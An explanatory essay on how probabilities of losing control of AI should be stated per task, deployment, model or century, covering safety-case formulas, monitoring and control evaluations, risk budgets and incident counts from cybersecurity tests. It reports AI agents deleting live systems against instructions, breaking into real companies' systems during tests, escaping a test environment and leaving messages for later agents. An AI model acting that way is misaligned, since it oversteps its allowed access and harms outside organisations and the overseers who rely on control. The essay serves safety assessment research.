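# Units for the probability of losing control of AI: per deployment, per model and for civilization as a whole

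## What does a probability of losing control of AI measure?

In writing about artificial intelligence, loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's effective control, with no clear way to regain it. The concern is about as old as computing, and Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, now lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that developers must assess. Assessing a risk normally involves estimating its likelihood, so people now attach percentages to a single test run, to one company's model and to humanity as a whole. Each percentage has a unit of risk, such as a run, a model or a century, and nobody can compare two percentages without knowing their units. Writers also disagree about what counts as loss of control.

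### What counts as losing control

The probability of "loss of control" within a year could be close to 100% or very small, depending on the definition. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science on general-purpose AI, the term means that AI systems are operating outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The EU's Code uses a much wider definition, which only requires that people can no longer reliably steer, change or switch off a model. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) points out that loss of control in the wider sense may already have happened. A coding system wiped a company's production database despite instructions to change nothing. The Code's definition arguably covers that case, but the International AI Safety Report's does not, because regaining control was simple.

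Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, propose grades of loss of control instead of a single threshold. They read 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They sort events by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. The threshold between the two lower grades is about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure adapted from one the US government used for national-level events. The scheme is rougher than its two axes suggest, because it uses the same damage estimate to measure both severity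 and persistence.

These grades poorly fit an outcome in which humanity survives but is permanently disempowered. Stix and colleagues leave disempowerment out of scope as too uncertain. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) can include it, because it first separates cases where regaining control is extremely costly from cases where it is impossible, and the impossible cases need not end in extinction. It divides the costly cases into adversarial ones, where an AI system works against human control, and accidental ones, where the cause is structural, such as many systems interacting faster than people can supervise them.

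The probability also depends on who loses control, and of what. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) treats control as a particular party's ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and distinguishes levels of it. A firm may lose control of an agent (an AI system that takes actions on its own) while the company that hosts it can still cut the power. According to *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025, but instead deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Someone lost control in that incident, but humanity as a whole did not.

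### Five things a figure has to state

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) write in *AI Loss of Control Risk* that even a 5% probability of the worst case should make governments treat the matter as a security priority, but they don't say over what period. The chance over ten years is about 40% if they mean 5% a year, but at most 5% if they mean 5% ever. Their argument holds either way because they offer the number as a threshold for concern, not an estimate. But nobody could check a probability without a stated period or compare it with another.

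Readers can use a figure only if they know the event, the systems covered, the exposure or period, the conditions assumed, and whether it gives the total risk or only an addition to it. The grades above describe the event. The systems covered are harder to specify because AI products share parts. A developer can make several products or later models from one trained model, called a base model. "Per model" might mean the base model and everything that descends from it, or one product among many. This choice affects more than the count, because a fault in a base model can reach every application that depends on it.

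Exposure is the amount of activity in which a failure could occur, measured in units such as runs, tasks or years. For a deployment, it depends on the deployment window, which is the stated period during which a given set of AI systems operates in a given setting. A one-week window and a one-year window are different units, even if the software is identical.

The conditions attached to a probability cause the most confusion. The International AI Safety Report says loss of control requires three things: systems capable of undermining human control, a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. A probability may be conditional on any of these. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sufficiently capable systems have a 20% chance of arriving by some date and that, if they arrive, there is a 5% chance of losing control by then. The overall probability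 is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%. Two people who agree on all of this could still quote different figures, 5% if they assume the systems arrive and 1% if they don't.

A probability of losing control is also conditional on the safeguards in place. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, note that a system that pursues unintended goals may remain under control if the safety measures around it are good enough. A control evaluation tests whether the safeguards would prevent serious harm even if the model were trying to cause it. Its result assumes a hostile model, so it leaves out the probability that the model is hostile.

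Developers gather such results in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a survey of research priorities from Singapore's AI safety institute, says that developers should use the safety case to model the risks and state their assumptions. A probability quoted from a safety case without those assumptions loses most of its meaning.

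Finally, a probability can measure either total risk or added risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world faces a 10% risk from everyone else's systems and a 10.2% risk once a certain developer's systems are included. The developer's marginal risk, meaning the risk its systems add, is 0.2 percentage points. A press release could truthfully give either the 10.2% total or the 0.2-point increase.

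### One per cent, read five ways

We can apply the bare figure "1%" to an invented world in which ten developers each release three models a year, each model goes into twenty deployments, and each deployment handles 10,000 tasks. All the numbers below are illustrative.

| "1% per ..." | Units in one year | Expected failures in one year | Expected failures in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| task | 6,000,000 | 60,000 | 6,000,000 |
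| deployment | 600 | 6 | 600 |
| model | 30 | 0.3 | 30 |
| developer-year | 10 | 0.1 | 10 |
| century, whole world | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The yearly rates in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 600 million. At 1% per task, something goes wrong about every nine minutes, so the event must be small and contained, because the world could not absorb anything worse that often. At 1% per deployment, a firm with a single deployment may find the risk tolerable, while a regulator looking at all deployments would see six failures a year. The figure per model covers everything the model ever does, including uses nobody planned at release. The figure per developer-year includes models that do not exist yet, and it rises if the developer becomes busier. The last row covers the whole world and comes to roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance each year, if the risk is spread evenly.

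The table gives expected numbers of failures, which are easy to mistake for the probability of at least one failure. The expected number is the number of units multiplied by the probability of failure for each, whether or not the failures are independent, but the probability of at least one failure depends on how the failures are related. If the 600 deployments fail independently, the chance that at least one fails within the year is 1 − 0.99<sup>600</sup>, or about 99.8%. Suppose instead that the only possible cause of failure is a hidden defect in a base model they all share. If the defect has a 1% chance of being present and would make every deployment fail, each deployment still has a 1% risk and the expected number of failures is still six, but the chance of at least one failure is 1%.

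For contained incidents, the expected number is often more useful than the probability of at least one, because the damage adds up. A permanent, global loss of control can happen only once, so its expected number equals its probability, and a forecast of "ten per century" makes no sense.

### Counting and believing

A probability per run can be estimated by counting failures. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tested 13 models on 400 simulated cases, with twenty variants of each of twenty scenarios. In the scenarios, agents pursued harmful aims while trying to escape notice. Another model, GPT-4.1, acted as the monitor and read the finished record of each case. A case counted as a failure only if the agent achieved the harmful aim and the monitor missed it. The resulting rate is a frequency, and anyone with the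 same models and scenarios could repeat the count. For any single scenario the rate is coarse, because with only twenty cases it moves in steps of five percentage points.

The same researchers also compute a "loss-of-control score" for each model. They measure misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and the ability to evade monitoring, mostly with existing benchmarks, and multiply the three results. Across models, the score correlates strongly with the average failure rate (0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation). It would be a mistake to read the score as a probability, though it looks much like one, because correlation does not depend on scale. If every failure rate were a thousandth of its simulated value, the correlation would still be 0.84. The score is evidence about which models are riskier than others, but it provides little evidence about how often any of them would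 fail in use.

Nobody can estimate the probability that humanity loses control of AI this century by counting past cases, because there are none. Huang and colleagues note that loss of control is fully observable only after it has happened, when it may be too late to respond. This probability is therefore a degree of belief, a measure of how confident someone is, given the evidence, about an event that can occur once. Degrees of belief are not arbitrary, because they have to obey the rules of probability and people can inspect a forecaster's record on other questions. But whether the number comes from a survey or a calculation, nobody can rerun the century to show that 1% was right and 10% wrong. Singapore AISI calls loss-of-control assessment "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science", and the International AI Safety Report attributes experts' disagreement about likelihood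 to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will behave and where people will deploy them.

Moving from the counted frequency to the belief requires judging how closely the test resembles the world, and the evidence on this is weak. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and none scored high on whether its findings carry over to real deployments. Their overall verdict, that loss of control is "weakly plausible", is a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence, which covered systems available up to mid-2025. They warn that it does not mean the risk is unlikely.

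### When there is no moment to count

All of this assumes that loss of control is an event with clear boundaries. The essay *Engineering a Safer World*, whose author modelled these risks at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes it as an unfolding process more than a decisive moment. The essay takes its title and method from a book by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. For example, an agent breaches its containment, a legislature misses its chance to pass a protective law or a court ruling weakens oversight, and companies automate their research, which leaves fewer people inside who might blow the whistle. Each step makes the next one easier, but no single step is the loss of control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also think gradual loss is the most likely kind. Bollinger and colleagues describe an ordinary version of it, in which operators check an agent's work less and less as it proves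 useful, and end up handing over authority that they never meant to give.

Small units, such as a single deployment, can miss a gradual loss of control. If every deployment for ten years ended without an incident, but governments and firms came to depend on AI so heavily that nobody could withdraw it, the failure rate per deployment would be zero even though control had been lost. A clean record can even contribute to the problem. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) draws on Leveson's finding that organisations grow complacent when nothing has failed, so a system of control may be inadequate well before any failure shows it.

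Classic probabilistic frameworks seem to have at least some use here, although some of the literature that Barrett and colleagues review concludes that they cannot apply at all. A forecaster can ask about a state at a date instead of an event. For example, they can estimate the probability that by 2040 the world has reached the highest of Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' warning levels, at which corrective measures no longer work. Whether the world has reached that level has a yes-or-no answer even if nobody notices when it happens. The forecast does need an agreed threshold, however, and Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear threshold even for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

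A gradual loss of control can't be assigned wholly to one deployment or one model, because it didn't happen inside any single one. Estimates for civilization as a whole may also omit it. The International AI Safety Report's discussion of loss of control sets aside passive loss, where people cede control by relying too much on AI, while Singapore AISI's definition includes it. A forecaster who adopts the report's narrower scope excludes gradual loss from the estimate.

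## How is the probability of failure estimated for one deployment?

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to fully describe a method for estimating the risk of one deployment. Its framework requires a developer to argue that the probability of its AI systems causing a catastrophe during the deployment window is below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1%.

A catastrophe in this sense means damage of a stated severity, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in losses. It includes disasters that people cause with an AI system's help, so it is not quite the same as loss of control. Clymer and colleagues want lower thresholds for worse outcomes, so 0.1% would be far too high for human extinction. They also tell developers to replace the vague word "catastrophe" with specific, checkable outcomes. One of their examples, a model's weights (the learned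 numbers that make it up) leaving the company's servers, is much closer to loss of control.

### What belongs to the deployment

The 0.1% covers all of the developer's AI systems, including those used inside the company, together with the ordinary software and the people needed to run them safely. Clymer and colleagues call this a macrosystem. Their example is the millions of copies of GPT-4 that OpenAI was running, plus the contractors who reviewed flagged outputs and the procedures for changing the deployment's scope.

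Nobody can test a collection of that size at once, so the developer divides it into subsystems, such as one copy of a model and the software that monitors it. The developer first estimates the chance that some subsystem causes an unacceptable outcome on its own, then the chance that several cause one together. The chance of at least one of two outcomes depends on how often they occur together. If each has a 0.06% chance (an invented figure), the chance of at least one is 0.06% if they always occur together, which is below a 0.1% threshold, and 0.12% if they never do, which is above it.

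It also helps to separate a failure from the harm it does. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, first fixes one unit of exposure (a request, session, transaction or decision) and one configuration of the system. It then follows Srivastava and Sah in multiplying the probability of a failure by the probability that the failure leads to harm and by the average severity of that harm. A dangerous output that a filter blocks counts as a failure but does no harm, so two developers could give very different rates for the same system if one counts dangerous outputs before the filter and the other counts them after it. The calculations below use the probability of harm.

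Some of the inputs come from control evaluations. Researchers measure failures on trial tasks, assume a worst-case model and then scale the result to a planned deployment, which is the most difficult step.

### The formula that ignores the developer

A simple way to scale up from one subsystem to *n* is to assume that each independently has probability *p* of causing an unacceptable outcome. The probability that all of them avoid it is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the probability that at least one causes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

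This formula makes large deployments look impossible to make safe. With an illustrative *p* of one in a million and a million subsystems, the risk is about 63%. Reducing it to 0.1% would require a risk of about one in a billion for each subsystem, which is far too small to establish by testing.

Clymer and colleagues call this model naive and say it is wrong for several reasons, though they explain only one, which is that developers may notice failed attempts and respond. If a company catches one copy of a model trying to cause a catastrophe, it will probably scrutinize every similar copy more closely, which changes the odds for later attempts. The naive formula assumes that the odds stay the same no matter how many attempts the company catches.

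### Success before the first capture

The alternative formula needs an assumption about the developer's response policy, which is Clymer and colleagues' term for what the developer does after a failed attempt. For clarity, they assume an extreme policy in which a developer that catches a clear and competent attempt withdraws all its AI systems until evaluators have approved the safety case again. Under this policy, a catastrophe happens only if some attempt succeeds before the developer catches any.

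Each attempt can end in three ways. It succeeds with probability *s*, the developer catches it with probability *c*, or neither happens and the model is free to try again. The chance of success on the first attempt is *s*. To succeed on the second, the model must first have an attempt that ends in neither, so the chance is (1 − *s* − *c*)*s*. For the third it is (1 − *s* − *c*)<sup>2</sup>*s*, and so on. These terms form a geometric series, which adds up to *s* / (*s* + *c*). In Clymer and colleagues' notation, the chance of success before capture is

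P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)].

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time and the developer catches it 20% of the time. The chance of a success before the first catch is 0.001 / 0.201, or about 0.5%. If the model instead made 10,000 independent attempts and the developer never responded to catching one, the chance of at least one success would be 99.995%. The results differ so much because, under the response policy, the attempts end after about five on average.

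The result depends only on the ratio of captures to successes. If a monitor catches 2% of attempts instead of 20%, the risk rises from 0.5% to about 4.8%, even though each attempt is no more likely to succeed. Poor monitoring is therefore dangerous even when an attack is very hard to carry out.

The formula treats attempts as independent, with the same odds every time. Clymer and colleagues point out that this is false, because a model that tries and escapes notice may learn about the safeguards. If the first such attempt raises the later chance of success from 0.1% to 1%, the overall chance of success before the model is caught is about 3.9%, roughly eight times the original figure. They propose giving the model a generous number of failed practice attempts before measuring how often it succeeds. This seems sensible, but it works only if the practice teaches the model at least as much as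 real use would.

The response policy may be the weaker assumption, because real responses are often milder than a full withdrawal. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes an AI lab whose options after an incident include patching its monitoring, changing how it trains its models and switching to a weaker model it trusts more. Another developer promises to pause development "when necessary", but according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the developer gives too little detail about what would trigger a pause. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* considers developers who keep deploying a model after finding evidence that it is secretly working against them.

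If the developer instead issues a useless patch after each capture and withdraws the model only at the tenth, the same invented numbers give a chance of success before then of 1 − (0.2 / 0.201)<sup>10</sup>, or about 4.9%. That is nearly ten times the figure for withdrawal at the first capture. A good patch would lower the chance. But a developer who quotes the 0.5% is promising to withdraw the model at the first capture, and the figure is wrong if the developer would not keep that promise.

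The formula also assumes that attempts come one after another. If 1,000 subsystems each made one attempt at the same moment, the chance of at least one success would be about 63% whatever the response policy, because all the attempts would be over before anyone could respond. Clymer and colleagues discuss simultaneous misbehaviour in the part of their framework on subsystems acting together. They suggest ways to investigate it, such as measuring whether the systems could communicate without being noticed, but offer no formula.

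### The chance that the model tries at all

The estimate so far is for a model that is trying to cause a catastrophe, but most models may never try. Clymer and colleagues therefore split the risk into two factors. The first is the probability of at least one competent attempt during the deployment window. The second is the probability that, if there is such an attempt, one succeeds before the developer catches one.

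Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model attempts anything. This number is also invented, and in practice it would be a degree of belief. If a model that makes an attempt has a 0.5% chance of succeeding before it is caught, the risk for the deployment is 0.05 × 0.005 = 0.025%, or one in 4,000. This is a quarter of the 0.1% threshold.

The 5% applies once to the whole deployment, because training has either produced a model that will try to cause a catastrophe or it has not, and the same model then does every task. The table compares this with the mistake of applying the 5% separately to each task. It uses the same invented numbers and assumes that a hostile model makes an attempt on every task.

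| Tasks | New 5% chance on each task, no response | One 5% chance for the deployment, no response | One 5% chance for the deployment, withdrawal at first capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.022% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.48% | 0.025% |
| 1,000 | 4.9% | 3.2% | 0.025% |
| 10,000 | 39% | 5.0% | 0.025% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 5.0% | 0.025% |

For small deployments the three columns give similar figures, but at 100,000 tasks the highest and lowest differ by a factor of about 4,000. When there is one chance for the whole deployment, the risk can never exceed 5%, because there is a 95% chance that the model is not hostile. With a prompt withdrawal, the risk stops growing after a few dozen tasks. The figures in both of these columns are proportional to the 5%, so they would be ten times higher if the true chance of a hostile model were 50%. Running more tasks safely in a test would not necessarily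 reveal the mistake, since a hostile model might behave well until it was deployed.

Ordinary errors can often be treated as having a new chance of occurring on each task. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates how often a model gives an unsafe answer by running the same prompts many times, in one comparison collecting 9,000 answers per model to 90 prompts. The expected number of failures in use grows in proportion to the number of queries, because a chatbot stays in use after a bad answer and each new query could produce another.

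Some dangerous behaviour probably falls between the two pictures. A model might be harmless except in rare circumstances, which a larger deployment is more likely to encounter. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives the example of a failure triggered by about one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably miss it, while a deployment of ten billion would encounter it about a hundred times. Researchers can try to forecast such failures by scoring how close each test prompt comes to causing one and extrapolating from the highest scores. The forecast tends to be too low if real users send a rare kind of prompt that the test did not include.

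The first factor in Clymer and colleagues' calculation may, for a catastrophe, grow with the number of tasks, up to some limit. A developer who treats this factor as fixed needs a reason to think the test covered the circumstances in which the model would misbehave.

### Harm that needs one failure, and harm that needs many

All the calculations above concern harms that a single success is enough to cause. Other harms need many small errors, so a developer can tolerate some errors as long as they don't add up to such a harm.

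In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider an AI agent that does research for an AI company inside a sealed datacentre and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The company trains the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a judge's verdict determines their rewards. This is meant to make honesty the best strategy. The agent will still make some mistakes even if the training works, so Buhl and colleagues argue that it errs in at most a fraction ε of cases, and that this limit holds during deployment because the training continues.

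Buhl and colleagues then ask how many bad actions sabotage would require, and call this number *Z*. If the agent takes *n* actions in one run of the datacentre, it should make no more than about ε*n* errors. The deployment is safe from sabotage if ε*n* is well below *Z*. They treat every error as if it contributed to sabotage, because the errors that survive training might be the ones a hostile agent would choose.

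An example with invented numbers shows how much *Z* matters. The agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, each with an independent 0.1% chance of error, so it makes one error per run on average.

- If one error is enough for serious harm, the chance of harm in a run is about 63%.
- If harm needs ten errors, the chance is about one in nine million.

The second figure is reassuring only if the errors are spread out across runs. The average error rate would also be 0.1% if the agent behaved perfectly in 999 runs out of 1,000 and made an error in every action of the remaining one. The chance of ten errors in a given run would then be 0.1%, about 9,000 times higher. A limit on errors within each run would rule this out, unlike a limit on the average over all runs.

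The estimate also depends on errors not accumulating across runs. If the agent can carry a plan from one run to the next, ten runs amount to a single run of 10,000 actions, and the chance of at least ten errors rises to about 54%. Buhl and colleagues therefore propose resetting the datacentre after each run. They admit that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they come from the same underlying system. They also say that current techniques can't support a strong argument of this kind, and that such an argument fails where a few errors could do great harm.

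*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which an AI system checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To do severe harm to 100 users, the system might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of them, or 10,000 in total. If each misjudgment has an independent probability of 1%, the chance of all of them is 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. The paper rightly presents this figure only as a rough guide to scale. If one mistaken belief about mental health caused every misjudgment, the chance of all 10,000 would be 1%. Requiring many errors therefore gives only weak protection against a single cause that produces them all.

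### A risk budget for the whole deployment

A system can approve each of its actions separately and still take on too much risk in total. Two papers from 2026 therefore set a risk limit for the whole deployment as well as for each step.

Bengio and colleagues propose a system that is meant to predict honestly without having goals of its own. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail estimates how much releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, compared with withholding it. (Log-odds are the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the harm, so adding a fixed amount to them multiplies the odds by a fixed factor.) If the increase reaches a set limit, the guardrail withholds the answer. A second limit applies to the increase from all the answers released during the deployment, compared with releasing none.

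Meeting the first limit does not guarantee meeting the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the harm initially has a probability of one in a million and that each answer adds 0.01 to its log-odds, which raises the odds by about 1%. Every answer would meet a limit of 0.02. But if the increases add up, 1,000 answers multiply the odds by about 22,000 and bring the probability to about 2.2%.

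Bengio and colleagues therefore list the whole-deployment condition as a separate assumption, which someone has to check or accept for each deployment. For a deployment of limited length, the developer could divide the total budget among the answers, equally or by tracking how much earlier answers have used. But that requires knowing how the small increases combine, which Bengio and colleagues leave for the developer to establish.

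Their budget limits marginal risk, meaning how much the system adds to a risk that already exists, rather than the total probability of harm. An overall limit of 1 on the increase in log-odds lets the odds grow by a factor of up to about 2.7. That could raise a risk of one in a million to just under three in a million, or a 10% risk to about 23%. The paper's main theorem bounds a different probability, the chance that training produces a system that would break the whole-deployment limit. Chance enters once here too, when the developer trains the system. The paper acknowledges that neither quantity in this bound can be computed directly in practice.

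*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) divides the budget more explicitly. It proposes a system that monitors an AI system in use and restricts it when its risk gets too high. The monitor tracks the risk from three components (the data, the hardware and the model) and sets a limit for each. The developer chooses the budget, δ, which is the probability it will accept that any component exceeds its limit at any of the next *T* steps. With three components checked at each step, the simplest rule divides δ equally among the 3*T* checks, giving each a probability of δ/(3*T*). For a budget of 1% over 1,000 steps, each component is allowed a one in 300,000 chance of exceeding its limit at each step.

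The rule works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, however the events are related, so unlike the naive formula, it doesn't assume independence. But it can be much too strict. If the components always exceeded their limits together and at every step, the total risk would be one in 300,000 rather than 1%, and the developer would have restricted a useful system for very little benefit.

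A more serious difficulty is that the guarantee holds only if the monitor estimates these tiny probabilities accurately. Any underestimate must be smaller than the allowance and already subtracted from it. Even an error of one in 100,000 would be three times the whole allowance. Banerjee and Raju have not yet tested the system in large-scale experiments. δ is also not the probability of a catastrophe, because a component can exceed its risk limit without any harm following.

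### When the figure expires

An estimate applies only to the deployment the developer described, and companies often change their deployments. The simplest change is to add tasks. Ten times as many tasks hardly change the probability of failure if the danger is a hostile model that the developer would catch early. They make a failure set off by rare prompts up to ten times as likely, and they can have a far larger effect on a harm that needs many errors, as the jump from one in nine million to 54% shows. A developer can't judge whether adding tasks matters without knowing which kind of harm it faces.

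New permissions can make the estimate invalid even if the number of tasks stays the same. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a deployment that evaluators assessed under restricted access may carry different risks once the system has more powerful tools, different users or a different institutional setting. In the calculations above, better tools could raise the chance that an attempt succeeds or reduce the number of errors needed for harm. The old test results would still be accurate for the deployment as it was tested, but not for the changed one.

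A changed model also needs a new estimate, even if the product keeps its name. Each replacement could be hostile, so a single 5% chance of hostility doesn't cover a deployment that runs on five successive models, although the chances may be closely related if the models share their training. Continued training can also change the estimate. Buhl and colleagues rely on it to keep the error rate down, but they note that it could make the agent more capable, and a more capable agent might need fewer bad actions to sabotage the research.

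Clymer and colleagues would require a fresh assessment before the deployment window is extended, as regulators do when they renew certifications in other industries. They would also have auditors monitor the deployment throughout and revoke its approval if new evidence undermined the safety case, since users may discover ways around the safeguards that were unknown at the start. Even a careful renewal adds to the total risk. A developer that renews a three-month window for ten years, with a 0.1% threshold each time, accepts a total risk of up to 4% over the 40 windows.

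## What can be learned from incidents counted per test run?

The examples above use invented failure rates, but Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published counts that give a real one. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), based on a review of its cybersecurity test records, reports three incidents in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems, out of 141,006 test runs. That is one incident per 47,002 runs.

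### What the 141,006 runs are

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to find secret information on another machine in a simulated network. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security-testing firm that supplied the exercises, had left a connection open. Anthropic also ran the models without the safeguards it adds to its released products, to measure what they could do without them.

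The three incidents involved six runs. Four were repeats of one exercise with Claude Opus 4.7, and all four reached the same organisation. Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model each caused one of the other two incidents, in a single run. Therefore, 6 of the 141,006 runs ended in a break-in, or 1 in 23,501, which is twice the rate of incidents per run.

Anthropic describes the 141,006 runs in its July review as runs "where Claude could have obtained internet access". It chose them because access seemed possible, whether or not each had a live connection. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's rating of its own overall risk as "low", the blogger thezvi takes the figure to mean 141,006 runs with open access to the internet, which Anthropic's wording doesn't support. The difference affects the incident rate, because a model without a connection can't break into anything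 outside. If only 10,000 of the runs had a live connection (an invented number), the rate among those would be 1 in 3,333.

In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January 2026. It came from a set of transcripts that the July search had missed, so it is not among the 141,006 runs. Dividing four by 141,006 would therefore count the incident but leave out the other runs in that set. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

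| Event | Number | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run with a break-in, July review | 6 | 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,501 |
| Incident, July review | 3 | 141,006 runs | 1 in 47,002 |
| Incident, wider search | 4 | 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access | 1 in 2.3 million |
| Incident, wider search | 4 | 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |

The highest rate is about 5,000 times the lowest, although the two describe almost the same events. Many of the transcripts in the last row must come from settings where a break-in was impossible, so that row's rate is probably the least informative, even though it looks the most reassuring.

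### How much a count of three can prove

Three incidents are too few to estimate the rate precisely, even with the right denominator. The uncertainty is usually expressed as a Poisson interval, which assumes that incidents occur independently at a constant average rate. The upper end is 8.77 incidents, the average at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing three or fewer. The lower end is 0.62, the average at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing three or more. Over 141,006 runs, these give a 95% interval from about 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000. The ends differ by a factor of 14, and they would differ by the same factor if the three incidents had occurred in a billion runs, because the factor depends only on the number of incidents.

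A test with no failures still gives an upper bound on the failure rate. As in the naive formula, the chance of no failure in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is close to e<sup>−*np*</sup> when *p*, the chance of failure per run, is small. This drops to 5% when *np* is about 3. A clean record would therefore be unlikely if the true rate were above 3/*n*, so statisticians take 3/*n* as the upper bound at 95% confidence. A review of 141,006 runs that found nothing would have given a bound of about 1 in 47,000. This happens to be the rate that Anthropic actually observed, but as a bound it would mean only that the true rate was probably no higher.

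When a test is small, the rule gives only a loose upper bound on the failure rate. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In ten of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Two models, Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, account for all ten. The other five models had no such incidents, but they had only 44 runs between them, so the upper bound on their combined failure rate is about 7%.

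Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one fails. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours. At 10 hours each, three million runs would take about 3,400 years of computing, although a developer could do many of them at once. Showing that a subsystem meets the one-in-a-billion risk in the naive formula would take three billion runs without a failure.

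To show by counting alone that a deployment has less than a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, a developer would need about 3,000 independent deployments without one, however many runs each deployment contained. Nobody will establish Clymer and colleagues' threshold that way, so a developer has to argue for it from what it knows about the model and the safeguards.

### Many runs, few trials

Both the Poisson interval and the 3/*n* rule assume that runs fail independently, but the incidents suggest that they don't. Four of the six failures came from one exercise. If Anthropic had spread its runs evenly over 50 test setups (an invented number) and six failures had fallen on them at random, the chance of at least four landing on the same setup would be about 1 in 8,600. The fourth incident and the research model's incident also used the same route to the internet, though they happened in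 different exercises.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. All runs in an environment share its configuration, which determines whether they are protected, so a mistake there exposes every run at once. Such a mistake is a common cause, meaning one defect that makes several systems or safeguards fail together.

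Allowing for this widens the interval. Suppose, as an extreme case, that one misunderstanding caused all three incidents and that such misunderstandings always produce three. Anthropic then observed only one independent event. The Poisson interval for a count of one is 0.025 to 5.57, which at three incidents per event becomes 0.076 to 16.7 incidents. The rate could be anywhere from 1 in 1.9 million to 1 in 8,400. The upper end is 220 times the lower end, compared with 14 times if the incidents were independent.

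It may be better to count setups than runs. Each of the three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, so if there were 50 setups, 3 of them, or 6%, produced an incident, with a 95% interval of about 1.3% to 17%. Another 100,000 runs of the same 50 setups would provide more information about those setups but very little about a new setup, which might have a fault of its own. For predicting the next set of tests, the sample size is therefore closer to 50 than to the 141,006 runs.

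Runs can also affect each other directly. In the UK institute's tests, one agent left public messages explaining how to reuse accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. A failure in one run therefore made failures in later runs more likely. Intervals calculated as if runs were independent don't account for this effect.

### One supplier, four developers

The dependence extends beyond Anthropic. In August Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test, and its spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026). *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google confirmed in September that Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May, also during an Irregular test. Google had felt that the break-ins did not require public disclosure,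 according to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026). A public tally can therefore miss incidents that a developer knows about.

OpenAI reported a similar case. In a separate case, its models escaped a test environment by exploiting an unknown vulnerability. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes that escape from the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic.

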